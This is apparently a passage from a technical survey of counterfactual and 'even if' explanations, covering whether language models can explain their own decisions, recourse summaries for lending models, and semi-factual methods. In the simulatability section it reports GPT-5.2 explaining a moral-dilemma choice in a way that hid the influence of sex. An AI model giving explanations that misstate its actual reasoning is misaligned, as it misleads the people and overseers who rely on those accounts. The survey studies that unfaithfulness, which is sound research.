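In all these examples, one program writes the edit and another makes the decision. The program that writes the edit needs no information about how the classifier works, because a user can run each edit through the classifier and request another if the decision doesn't change. To explain a decision, though, the instruction has to use the label the classifier gave, which may be wrong. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sentence with its *true* sentiment and asks for the opposite, for example turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". That makes sense for producing training data. But if a classifier had wrongly labelled "I love this movie" as negative, the edit would leave its decision unchanged and so wouldn't explain it.

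Asking a language model what would have changed *its own* decision is a different task, though the instruction can look almost the same. One prompt in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asks the model to make as few edits as possible to give a paragraph the opposite sentiment. In this task, the answer is a claim about the model itself, and researchers test it by giving the edited text back to the same model.

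To check a counterfactual that a large language model has written, users have to give the revised text back to the model in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six data sets. One task used school mathematics problems. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds and then doubles the total, which gives 16 pounds. When the researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first amount to 3 pounds, though 3.5 pounds would have worked. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model itself answered 26.

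On these problems, 0% to 13% of revisions, depending on the model, led to the intended answer in a new conversation, compared with 17% to 86% when the earlier exchange stayed in the context. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 0% to 86%, probably because the context included the number it was supposed to reach. On film reviews, which are easier, all but one model succeeded at least 84% of the time in a new conversation.

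### Do models know their own decision boundaries?

A language model can change an input enough to flip its own decision without being able to locate its decision boundary, just as anyone can guess that a mansion costs more than a small house. Testing whether it can locate the boundary requires knowing the smallest change that would have flipped the decision, which is nearly impossible to establish for free text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by turning small tables into text.

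In one study, researchers built three tasks with two to four features each and listed every possible combination of values: 1,920 people described by age and education, 1,600 houses, and 1,936 patients. They asked each language model whether the person earned more than $50,000, whether the house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether the patient had heart disease. Because they had an answer for every combination, they could find the exact closest counterfactual by Gower distance. The predictions didn't need to be correct, because the counterfactuals concerned only the model's own decisions.

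Then they asked the model to revise the data in each case so that its answer would have been different. In one version of the request, they gave no further instructions. In another, they asked for the smallest revision that would work and explained how to compute the distance. *Excess distance* is how much farther the model's revision was from the original data than the closest counterfactual was, averaged over the valid revisions.

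Suppose a model prices a house with 3,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors below $1.5 million, but would price it above that if it had 4,000 square feet. The closest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.03. If the model instead gives the largest house in the data as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is about 0.62. OpenAI's o3 gave this house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price.

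The table gives the range of each model's results across the three tasks.

| Model | Valid, plain request | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99–100% | 0.15–0.32 | 15–50% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14–0.41 | 10–25% | 0.01–0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89–94% | 0.11–0.41 | 11–34% | 0.01–0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78–93% | 0.06–0.30 | 10–25% | 0.01–0.03 |
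| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.11–0.47 | 18–67% | 0.02–0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99–100% | 0.15–0.38 | 19–52% | 0.01–0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.16–0.50 | 32–50% | 0.01–0.02 |

The plain request therefore produced revisions that worked but changed more than necessary, while the request for the smallest change produced revisions that mostly failed. The models found the exact closest counterfactual in 3% of cases with the plain request and 15% with the request for the smallest change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The small excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they were, because they cover only the revisions that worked. Many of those were for cases already near the boundary, where even a small change was enough.

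Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of one model's failed revisions failed under all 50, so the boundary was not simply unstable. Difficulty with the distance calculation might explain some of the failures for some models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. But the two DeepSeek models and o3 did so 98% to 100% of the time and still failed the main task. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other system would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

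The result also held for three other distance measures, although the paper seems to mislabel that test. It says the test used house prices, but the Gower figures match those for income. The main limitation is that the tasks are tiny. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Do newer and larger models do better?

Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals that flip their own decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a plain request, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 82% for the largest (70 billion), and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points, but most of the gain came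 at the smaller sizes. Llama's flip rate was already 80% at 8 billion parameters.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that smaller models tended to produce more valid counterfactuals than larger ones. Their table for the plain request doesn't support this. When two models from the same family are compared, the larger one is ahead in 12 of 18 comparisons, with one tie.

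Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to name the decisive words before editing them. This made the edits closer to the original in 15 of 20 settings and brought them more in line with the passages people had marked. They say it made the explanations less faithful, but the flip rate averaged over all settings was 63% with this step and 62% without it. The loss appears mainly in the largest models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, whose flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. Their results on sentence pairs deserve some caution because the example in their instructions gets the inference backwards, treating "An animal is running outside" as implying that a dog is chasing a ball.

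None of this shows that newer models are better at locating their decision boundaries. The study appeared in September 2026, but its models date from 2024, and it measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, not how far it was from the best possible edit. Mayne and colleagues had also already found high flip rates with the plain request, in models that changed the input far more than necessary.

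### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

Language models usually explain their answers in ordinary sentences rather than with edited inputs. Chen and colleagues proposed testing these explanations for *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to altered questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation was misleading.

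Chen and colleagues measure the precision and generality of explanations. *Precision* is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's actual answers. *Generality* is the variety of questions the explanation lets the reader answer, computed as one minus the average similarity between those questions. For example, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

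In one test, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten there, but it answered no when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there. Overall, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Writing the reasoning before the answer didn't improve precision much. Precision was unrelated to how convincing people found the explanations, so training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more accurate.

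The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Later studies have readers predict the answers twice, once without the explanation and once with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with people and language models as readers, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same design to compare explanations that list important features with explanations the model writes freely.

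The largest test of this kind is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If readers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG (normalized simulatability gain) is 0.10/0.30 = 33%. The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and most came from real data. The readers were five language models.

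Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, and raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that gave the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

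For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and hit the men, which showed that sex had influenced its choice in a way its explanation did not reveal.

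This more favourable result is compatible with the failure to find decision boundaries. A lender's model might explain that it refused an applicant mainly because of her debt, which would help a reader predict that she would do better with less debt, even if the model could not identify the threshold as 9,000. The readers were also language models, which may use such explanations differently from people. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as often as they agreed with each other, but on one of the two tasks people agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance.

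### When no label flips

A chatbot's answer may be a page long, and almost any change to the question alters some of the answer's wording. The same question may also produce different answers, because most chatbots generate text partly at random. So neither the usual definition of a counterfactual nor the usual test of validity applies directly.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, get a label for a language model's answers by passing them to a classifier. In their example, the language model GPT-2 wrote 100 stories in response to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and a sentiment classifier gave them a negative average score. Removing the word "horrible" made the average positive, although some stories were still negative. The counterfactual therefore applies to the average score, and a user who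 wanted almost no negative stories would need a different one.

Their search works much like that of Martens and Provost, but it replaces words with underscores and runs each altered request several times. One test looked for words in news headlines that led a model to write right-leaning articles. A set of words counted as an explanation if fewer than 5 of 10 articles leaned right with those words masked. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time, masking a word that has no effect will still give 4 or fewer in about one test in six, because each test has only ten runs. A search over a ten-word headline could therefore easily return a false explanation.

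A different approach is to compare the answers themselves. *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for the fewest masked and refilled words in a request $x_0$ that change the answer enough:

$$\min_{x}\; f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\bigr) \geq \delta,$$

where $f$ counts the masked and refilled words, $g$ scores the new answer against the old one, and δ is a threshold. If $g$ measures dissimilarity, no classifier is necessary, but the result then depends on what counts as similar. "You can repay early at no charge" and "You can repay early at a charge" share nearly all their words, and the difference may matter more to a borrower than a complete rewording would.

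Randomness affects this approach too. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) suggests requiring a high probability that the new answer is far from the old one. That probability needs to be compared with how often two answers to the unchanged question are that far apart. If this already happens 30% of the time, an edit that raises the figure to 35% explains very little.

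## Can counterfactuals be summarised for a group or a whole model?

An auditor checking a model before a lender starts using it may have thousands of refused applications to review. She wants to know whether the changes applicants would need to make are reasonable, and whether one group would need to change more than another. Individual counterfactuals are a poor way to find out. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) point out in *GLOBE-CE* that one person's counterfactual may suggest that a model is fair when it is biased overall. Several methods therefore look for a *global* counterfactual explanation, a short list of changes that would reverse the decision for as many refused applicants as possible.

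### Three refused applicants

Suppose the lender's original formula refuses three people. Applicant A is the loan applicant from the earlier sections.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Recent applications | Score | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 4 | −0.30 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 4 | −0.10 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 4 | −0.60 | 12 |

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, judge a summary by three quantities. *Effectiveness* is the share of refused people for whom at least one of the listed changes works. The *average cost* covers only those people and counts the cheapest change that works for each. The *size* is the number of changes on the list. Here are some summaries for the three applicants, with costs in MADs of income:

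| Summary | Size | Works for | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 |
| Income +6 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Income +12 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.20 |
| Income +6 or income +12 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.80 |
| More income, by a personal amount | 1 direction, 3 amounts | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |

The summary with the lowest average cost in the table is the one that fails most people, because the average leaves out people for whom none of its suggested changes work. A cost figure therefore means little without the effectiveness figure.

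A single change for everyone can also become arbitrarily large. If a fourth applicant had a score of −3, the shared raise would have to be 60 instead of 12, and A, B and C would each be told to earn 60 more. A longer list of changes avoids this but is harder to understand. Kavouras and colleagues note that choosing the best few changes is NP-hard, even when the possible changes are listed in advance.

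### A fixed change for each group

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents AReS, a method that summarises counterfactuals as if-then rules for described groups. For people who rent, for example, a rule might be "if income is in the 30s, then change it to the 40s". AReS builds candidate rules from combinations of feature values that occur in at least 1% of the data. It then selects the rules with the best weighted total for four goals: few failures, many people covered, features that are easy to change, and small changes. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules and 10 groups.

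Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest working out how hard each feature is to change by asking experts to compare two features at a time. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the difference between the costs $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ of two features determines the probability $p_{ij}$ that an expert calls feature $i$ the harder one to change:

$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta_i - \beta_j.$$

If three out of four experts think income is harder to change than debt, income's difficulty score is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than debt's. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew these proportions at random, so the reported scores don't reflect anyone's actual effort.

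AReS also sorts numerical features into bins, and its rules can only move a person from one bin to another. If income bins are 10 wide, applicant B's current income and the 42 she needs are both in the 40s, so a rule would move her to the 50s.

AReS guarantees only that its search reaches at least a fraction $1/(k + 2 + 1/k + \delta)$ of the best possible total, where $k$ is the number of constraints and δ is a small positive number. With three constraints, that is just under 19%. Rawal and Lakkaraju derive from this an upper limit of about 81% on the share of people who get advice that doesn't work. The actual results were much better for neural networks, where the rules worked for 99% of people in the COMPAS data and 78% in the German credit data. For a random forest on the credit data, they worked for only 40%. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules.

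The rules in AReS can overlap or leave gaps, so some people get several pieces of advice and others get none. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree instead. The tree assigns each person to exactly one leaf, and everyone in that leaf gets the same recommended change.

For each leaf, the method chooses the change that minimises the cost per person plus γ times the share of people for whom the change fails. If A, B and C share a leaf, the best choice is no change when γ is below 0.6, a raise of 2 between 0.6 and 1.2, a raise of 6 between 1.2 and 1.8, and a raise of 12 above 1.8. If the tree first splits on whether income is below 25, C gets her own leaf with a raise of 12, and A and B share a raise of 6. Such a split can never make the best possible summary worse, because both new leaves could keep the old change.

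An auditor has no obvious way to choose γ, and has to run the search again for each value she tries. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, a method that computes the whole Pareto front of cost against failures, so she can choose a trade-off afterwards. SOGAR first works out the cost and result of every possible change for every refused person, then looks these up while it searches for trees. Its trees are guaranteed to be optimal only among those with a limited depth, splits at fixed thresholds and, by default, changes to at most three features. If the search runs out of time, SOGAR returns the best trees found so far, without the guarantee.

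SOGAR measures the cost of a change as the largest percentile shift in any one feature, which is one of the two measures that Ustun and colleagues proposed. This measure ignores all the smaller shifts, so the advice stays short only because SOGAR limits it to three features.

### One direction with personal amounts

Ley and colleagues think that previous methods require too much uniformity. Their method, GLOBE-CE, gives everyone the same direction of change but lets the amount vary. It draws random directions of equal cost, keeps the one that reverses the most refusals, and tries up to 1,000 amounts for each person to find the smallest that works. With the direction "more income", A, B and C need raises of 6, 2 and 12. The total cost of these changes is no higher than with three separate explanations, because income is the lowest-cost feature to change for all three.

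A shared direction requires larger changes on average when people's nearest approvals lie in different directions. For example, the lender offers loans of up to 2 thousand or at least 8 thousand. The smallest change that gets a loan is to ask for 2 thousand less for someone who requested 4 thousand, and 2 thousand more for someone who requested 6 thousand. If both have to reduce their requests, the reductions are 2 thousand and 4 thousand, and the average change rises from 2 thousand to 3 thousand.

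Scaling a change has an obvious meaning for income but not for categories. Ley and colleagues prove that adding a scaled direction to one-hot columns is always equivalent to a list of if-then rules that all lead to the same category. Suppose the direction adds 0.5 to the column for owning a home, 0.1 to the column for living with family and nothing to the column for renting. Multiplying it by 2 or less changes nobody's housing. Above 2, renters become owners, and above 2.5, so do people who live with family. On the German credit data, the rules for account status reversed 81% of refusals at an average cost of 1.00. Adding rules for telephone and employment raised this to 94%, at an average cost of 1.12.

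Kavouras and colleagues object that a direction with personal amounts isn't really a short summary, because if 5,000 people need different amounts, the summary has to list 5,000 changes. Ley and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can read a range of amounts much more easily than a range of directions. A chart of the raises people need may be more useful to an auditor than a single figure, but it is less useful to someone who has to design one policy for everybody.

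### Grouping people by what they need

Kavouras and colleagues keep the changes fixed and put more effort into forming the groups. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, has an income of 90, a debt of 45 and 4 recent applications. Her score is 4.50 − 4.50 − 0.60 = −0.60. Her features are very different from C's, but they need the same raise. A program that grouped people only by their features would put C with A and B, not with D.

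C-GLANCE, one of the two algorithms in GLANCE, starts with many small clusters of similar people and finds several different changes that work for the centre of each. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where distance is the distance between their centres plus the distance between their average changes. C and D can end up together, depending on how the two distances are scaled. When only the chosen number of clusters is left, C-GLANCE keeps the change that works for the most people in each cluster. This choice depends only on how many people the change works for, so a cluster of A, B and C would get the raise of 12.

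Under C-GLANCE, each person can pick the easiest change on the list that would reverse the decision. The other algorithm, T-GLANCE, builds a tree, and an auditor can specify which features it may split on. If she allows only housing, she gets one change for renters and one for owners.

### Target regions

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, a method that describes where people should end up instead of how far they should move. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model and searches the tree for large regions where the model almost always gives the desired decision. Each region becomes a rule. *Metarules* then match people to rules. The matching favours rules that require few features to change and, among those, rules whose regions contain many real cases.

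On the Adult data, T-CREx found that an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week would probably be predicted to have a high income if they were married and had a bachelor's degree. This rule applies only while their age stays between 40 and 51 and they work 40 hours or fewer. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. Such "while keeping" conditions are useful because they show people which changes would make the advice invalid. But the method cannot exclude impossible changes, so its rules can require someone to be younger.

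A rule that holds "almost always" can have exceptions. Suppose the tree's rule is that the lender approves 90% of applicants with an income of at least 40, a debt of at most 15 and at most 4 recent applications. A can meet these conditions with a raise of 10 and C with a raise of 20, and the lender would approve both. B already meets them, but the lender refused her, so the rule doesn't show her what to change.

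### How the methods compare

Kavouras and colleagues compared methods on five data sets with three kinds of model. Their main test allowed at most four changes. The table shows effectiveness and average cost on the Adult data. Moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range or changing a category has a cost of 1. Fast AReS is a quicker version of AReS.

| Method | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
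| Fast AReS | 12%, cost 1.0 | 6%, cost 1.0 |
| Counterfactual explanation trees | no result after 20 hours | no result after 20 hours |
| GLOBE-CE | 99.9%, cost 4.2 | 83%, cost 30.1 |
| C-GLANCE | 100%, cost 4.6 | 99.9%, cost 6.0 |
| T-GLANCE | 100%, cost 4.4 | 99.9%, cost 1.8 |

C-GLANCE was at least as good as a rival on both measures, and better on one, in 39 of 72 comparisons. The reverse was true in one comparison. Yet C-GLANCE beat Fast AReS on both measures in only 1 of 15 comparisons, because a method that helps only the people closest to approval will always seem to require small changes.

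These figures depend heavily on who ran the test. For a neural network on the credit card default data, Ley and colleagues report that Fast AReS worked for 99.8% of people, while Kavouras and colleagues report 19%. For GLOBE-CE on the HELOC data, they report 93% and 43% respectively, and the 43% figure varied by 47 percentage points between data splits. The two groups trained different networks, and each found that its own method did best.

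The CEL benchmark of Furman et al., which runs every method on the same models and data splits, is more neutral. Among methods that make one summary for everyone, GLOBE-CE and a version of GLANCE with a single group had perfect or nearly perfect validity. AReS reached a validity of only 0.17 on the Adult data. When it succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer than those of GLANCE but changed more features. Furman et al. describe AReS as looking for one fixed change for the whole population, whereas the original paper allows up to 20 rules, so the benchmark may understate its performance. But Fast AReS did no better on the Adult data in tests by Kavouras et al.

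Among the benchmarked methods that divide people into groups, GLANCE produced valid counterfactuals consistently more often than T-CREx. T-CREx's counterfactuals were closer and more realistic, but its success rates were very low. This seems to conflict with Bewley and colleagues' finding that the model gave the desired decision to most real cases inside T-CREx's regions. The results probably differ because most of those cases lie well inside a region, while a person who makes the smallest change stops at its edge, where an unfavourable decision is more likely.

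### Finding bias with a summary

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether people could spot bias from a summary. They built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features, and showed 21 participants either AReS's rules or averages of individual explanations. With the rules, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly. With the averages, 20% noticed it and nobody described it correctly. The model was a set of AReS-style rules, which must have helped the participants who saw AReS's rules. With a neural network, 89% noticed the bias using the rules and 44% using the averages. With logistic regression, 89% noticed it using either. All three models were biased, so the study doesn't show how often people would see bias in a summary of an unbiased model.

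Ley and colleagues designed a harder case, in which a model sets stricter rules for women, but most of the women it refuses already meet nearly all of them and need only one change, with a difficulty score of 1. Most of the refused men need changes that score 2, so approval is generally harder for them to reach. Seven of the eight participants who saw AReS's rules said the required changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven of the eight who used GLOBE-CE, which also shows how many people each change applies to, described it correctly. The groups were small, but the example shows why an auditor needs to know how many people each rule affects.

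### People at the edge of a group

A summary with accurate numbers can still mislead. Suppose two groups each have three applicants, who need raises of 2, 6 and 12 to get a favourable decision. If the summary recommends a raise of 12 for one group and 6 for the other, the first group seems to need twice as large a raise. But the model treats both groups alike, and the second group's recommended raise is smaller only because it is not enough for one of its three applicants.

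A summary with high effectiveness can also fail everyone in a minority group. If 5% of refused applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories, a summary that fails all of them can still be 95% effective. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in AReS may mask bias, especially against groups that are rare in the data.

People at the edge of a group can get poor advice even when following it would change the decision. Furman et al. found that a change shared by a group tends to push its outlying members into regions with few real cases, more often than methods for individuals do. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend using a summary to decide where to look more closely, not as evidence that a model is unfair. For the raise of 12 thousand, that means comparing it with what each person needs. It is exactly enough for C, but 6 thousand more than A needs and 10 thousand more than B needs.

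## What do "even if" explanations add?

Every explanation so far describes a change that reverses a decision. A *semi-factual* describes a change that leaves the decision as it was, usually in a sentence that begins with "even if". With an income of 35 instead of 30, the loan applicant's score would have been −0.05, so the lender could truthfully tell her, "Even if your income had been 35,000, we would still have refused you."

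She learns from this that a raise of 5,000 would not get her the loan. The counterfactual "with an income of 36,000 we would have approved you" is more useful to her because it names an amount that works. If she knows that 36,000 is the smallest such amount, she can also work out the semi-factual. She can't tell from the semi-factual alone whether she needs 36,000 or 60,000.

A semi-factual adds more when no counterfactual exists for the feature a person has in mind. The applicant from the first section who earns only 10, with the same debt and applications, can't get approved by reducing her debt alone, since her score would be −0.10 even with no debt. She would learn this from "Even if you had paid off your whole debt, we would still have refused you", but not from the counterfactual about income, which is 36 for her too.

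### Looking for the largest change

A good semi-factual is far from the query point in the feature that matters, whereas a good counterfactual is close to it. The loan applicant learns little from "even if your income had been 31", though it is true, because she would hardly expect a raise of 1 to be enough. From "even if your income had been 35", she learns that no raise up to 5 would be enough.

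According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of a semi-factual, and any definition has to balance two conflicting aims: changing the input as much as possible and changing few features. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, treat these as two objectives. For a chosen key feature $k$, they look for an altered input $x'$ that solves

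$$\max_{x'} |x'_k - x_k| \quad \text{and} \quad \min_{x'} \sum_{j \neq k} |x'_j - x_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = h(x), \quad |\log p(x') - \mu| \leq 1.5\,\sigma,$$

where $h$ is the model's decision, $p$ is the estimated density of the data, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log density. The last condition keeps the result plausible. Here are three candidates for the loan applicant, with income as the key feature and 4 applications throughout:

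| Altered input | Change in income | Change in debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35, debt 12 | 5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Income 45, debt 17 | 15 | 5 | −0.05 |
| Income 0, debt 12 | 30 | 0 | −1.80 |

The second candidate goes further than the first, but only because the debt rises too. The third scores best on both objectives but is useless, since she already knows that earning nothing would not have helped. The plausibility condition may exclude an income of 0 but probably not an income of 10, which is further from 30 than 35 is. A program therefore also needs the direction of change the person cares about as an input.

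### From psychology to past cases

Psychologists studied "even if" before computer scientists used it to explain decisions. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner who sprains an ankle, chooses an older painkiller with known side effects over a newer one, feels ill during the race and finishes fourth. Some students then completed a thought beginning "even if", others one beginning "if only", and the rest neither. All rated on nine-point scales how much the choice of drug had led to the failure and how bad they would feel.

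| Thought completed | Choice of drug as a cause | Feeling bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Even if" | 4.82 | 6.68 |
| "If only" | 5.23 | 7.29 |
| None | 5.67 | 7.30 |

"Even if" thoughts lowered both ratings compared with no thought, while "if only" thoughts made no reliable difference. Ratings of regret and self-blame did not change reliably either.

McCloy and Byrne also varied the ending of the story. This version of the task resembles a lender's explanation more closely, because the students received the information instead of inventing it. Students rated the choice of drug 4.26 as a cause when they read that the newer drug had the same side effects, 5.25 without this information, and 6.23 when they read that the newer drug had no side effects. By analogy, an applicant who reads that a higher income would not have helped may conclude that income matters little. She would be wrong under the lender's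 formula, because income raises the score more per MAD than any other feature.

Computer scientists came to semi-factuals through *a fortiori* arguments, which support a claim with a more extreme case. In their 2023 review, *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane trace this approach to work by Doyle and colleagues in 2004. The 2004 program justified discharging a patient with a moderate temperature by showing a past patient who was discharged with a much higher one. Experts had to specify by hand how convincing each difference between patients was.

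In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham removed the need for this. Their method fits a logistic regression to past cases around the query point, then shows the neighbour with the same decision that the regression places closest to the decision boundary. For the loan applicant, this might be a refused customer with an income of 35, a debt of 12 and 4 applications. People who saw such cases were more satisfied and more confident than those who saw the most similar case, but these results do not show that their confidence was justified.

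Aryal and Keane's review also lists requirements for a semi-factual. It should keep the decision the same while changing few features, ideally one, and the change should be plausible and possible to make. People should find it convincing even if it surprises them, and it should alter their view of how much the feature matters. It should not mislead them, for example by relying on a hidden change in another variable. Aryal and Keane doubt that any current method meets all these requirements.

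It then compares five methods on seven data sets, including a new baseline called Most Distant Neighbours (MDN). MDN searches past cases with the same decision and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{number of features shared with the query point}}{\text{number of features}} + \frac{\text{difference in the key feature}}{\text{largest such difference}}.$$

Suppose the only refused customers with higher incomes than the applicant are the one just described, whose income is 35, and applicant D from the previous section (income 90, debt 45, 4 applications). MDN gives the first a score of 2/3 + 5/60 = 0.75 and D a score of 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, so it picks D. "Even if your income had been 90,000" would mislead the applicant, because with her own debt of 12, the lender would give her a score of 2.70 at an income of 90.

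The benchmark shows the same weakness. MDN ranked first on three of six measures. All three concern distance from the query point, and one is MDN's own scoring formula. But on three data sets, every case it found differed from the query point in three or more features. The method of Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham came a close second on distance and changed fewer features.

### PIECE: stopping short of the boundary

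Some methods find a semi-factual on the way to a counterfactual. Aryal and Keane's *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) calls them counterfactual-guided. One of them, PIECE, explains image classifiers. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, describe steps that, for a digit correctly labelled 9, work as follows:

1. PIECE alters the image until the network first gives it another label, such as 4, and adopts that label as the counterfactual class.
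2. It looks at the units in the network's last layer before the output, and estimates how often and how strongly each unit fires for images that the network labels 4. It marks a unit as *exceptional* if its value for this image has a probability below 5% among those images. If a unit fires for 98% of the 4s but is silent here, its silence is exceptional.
3. Starting with the least probable value, it sets each exceptional unit to its expected value for a 4, but only if this moves the network towards the label 4. For a counterfactual it makes all these changes. For a semi-factual it stops just before the change that would flip the label.
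4. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images, to find an image that gives the units roughly these values.

Suppose the network's output for 9 is 5 points above its output for 4, and three changes would reduce this lead by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.2. After two changes the lead is 1, and the third would make it −0.2, so PIECE stops after two. In one of the paper's examples, the network still labels the resulting image 9, though its loop is so open that it resembles a 4. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes an earlier version of PIECE that showed the closest training image instead of using the GAN.

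Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with two methods that make small edits, letting each alter the image as far as it could without changing the label. On 60 images of digits, PIECE changed the pixels more, even when all three methods had moved equally far in the network's last layer. But some measures of plausibility got worse as PIECE changed more units. Kenny and Keane also assumed that a larger change makes a better explanation, and they had no people judge the images.

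### Improving a good outcome

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval, while an approved applicant may want to know how much her circumstances could change without losing it. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, therefore produce semi-factuals for people who already have the decision they wanted. Suppose the lender has approved someone with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 4 recent applications, whose score is 0.60. She would still be approved even if her debt rose to 14, or even if she worked fewer hours and her income fell to 28.

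Their method maximises *gain*, the benefit that a change brings to the person. Gain is positive if the change goes in the direction she wants and negative if it goes the other way, so somebody has to define it for each person. The search looks for $m$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ that solve

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_m} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(x, a_i)\, G(x, a_i) + \gamma R \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x, a_i) > 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

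$G$ is the gain and $P$ the plausibility of the result. Because the formula multiplies them, a large gain adds little if the result is implausible. $R$ is the average distance between the results, which rewards diversity. $H$ is the lowest model output among inputs close to the result, minus the approval threshold, so a positive $H$ means that the person would still be approved after small deviations from the result. If the lender wanted to leave room for one more credit application, the approved applicant's limits would be a debt of 12.5 instead of 14, or an income of 31 instead of 28.

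Gain can also include knock-on effects. If she works fewer hours, her income falls too, and a causal model of the features can account for both changes. One version of the program, S-GEN, uses a causal model and the classifier's gradient. It increases the gain step by step, samples points around each result, and goes back one step if any of them loses the good outcome. The other version is a genetic algorithm that requires only the classifier's decisions. It favours sets of candidates whose randomly altered copies keep the good outcome.

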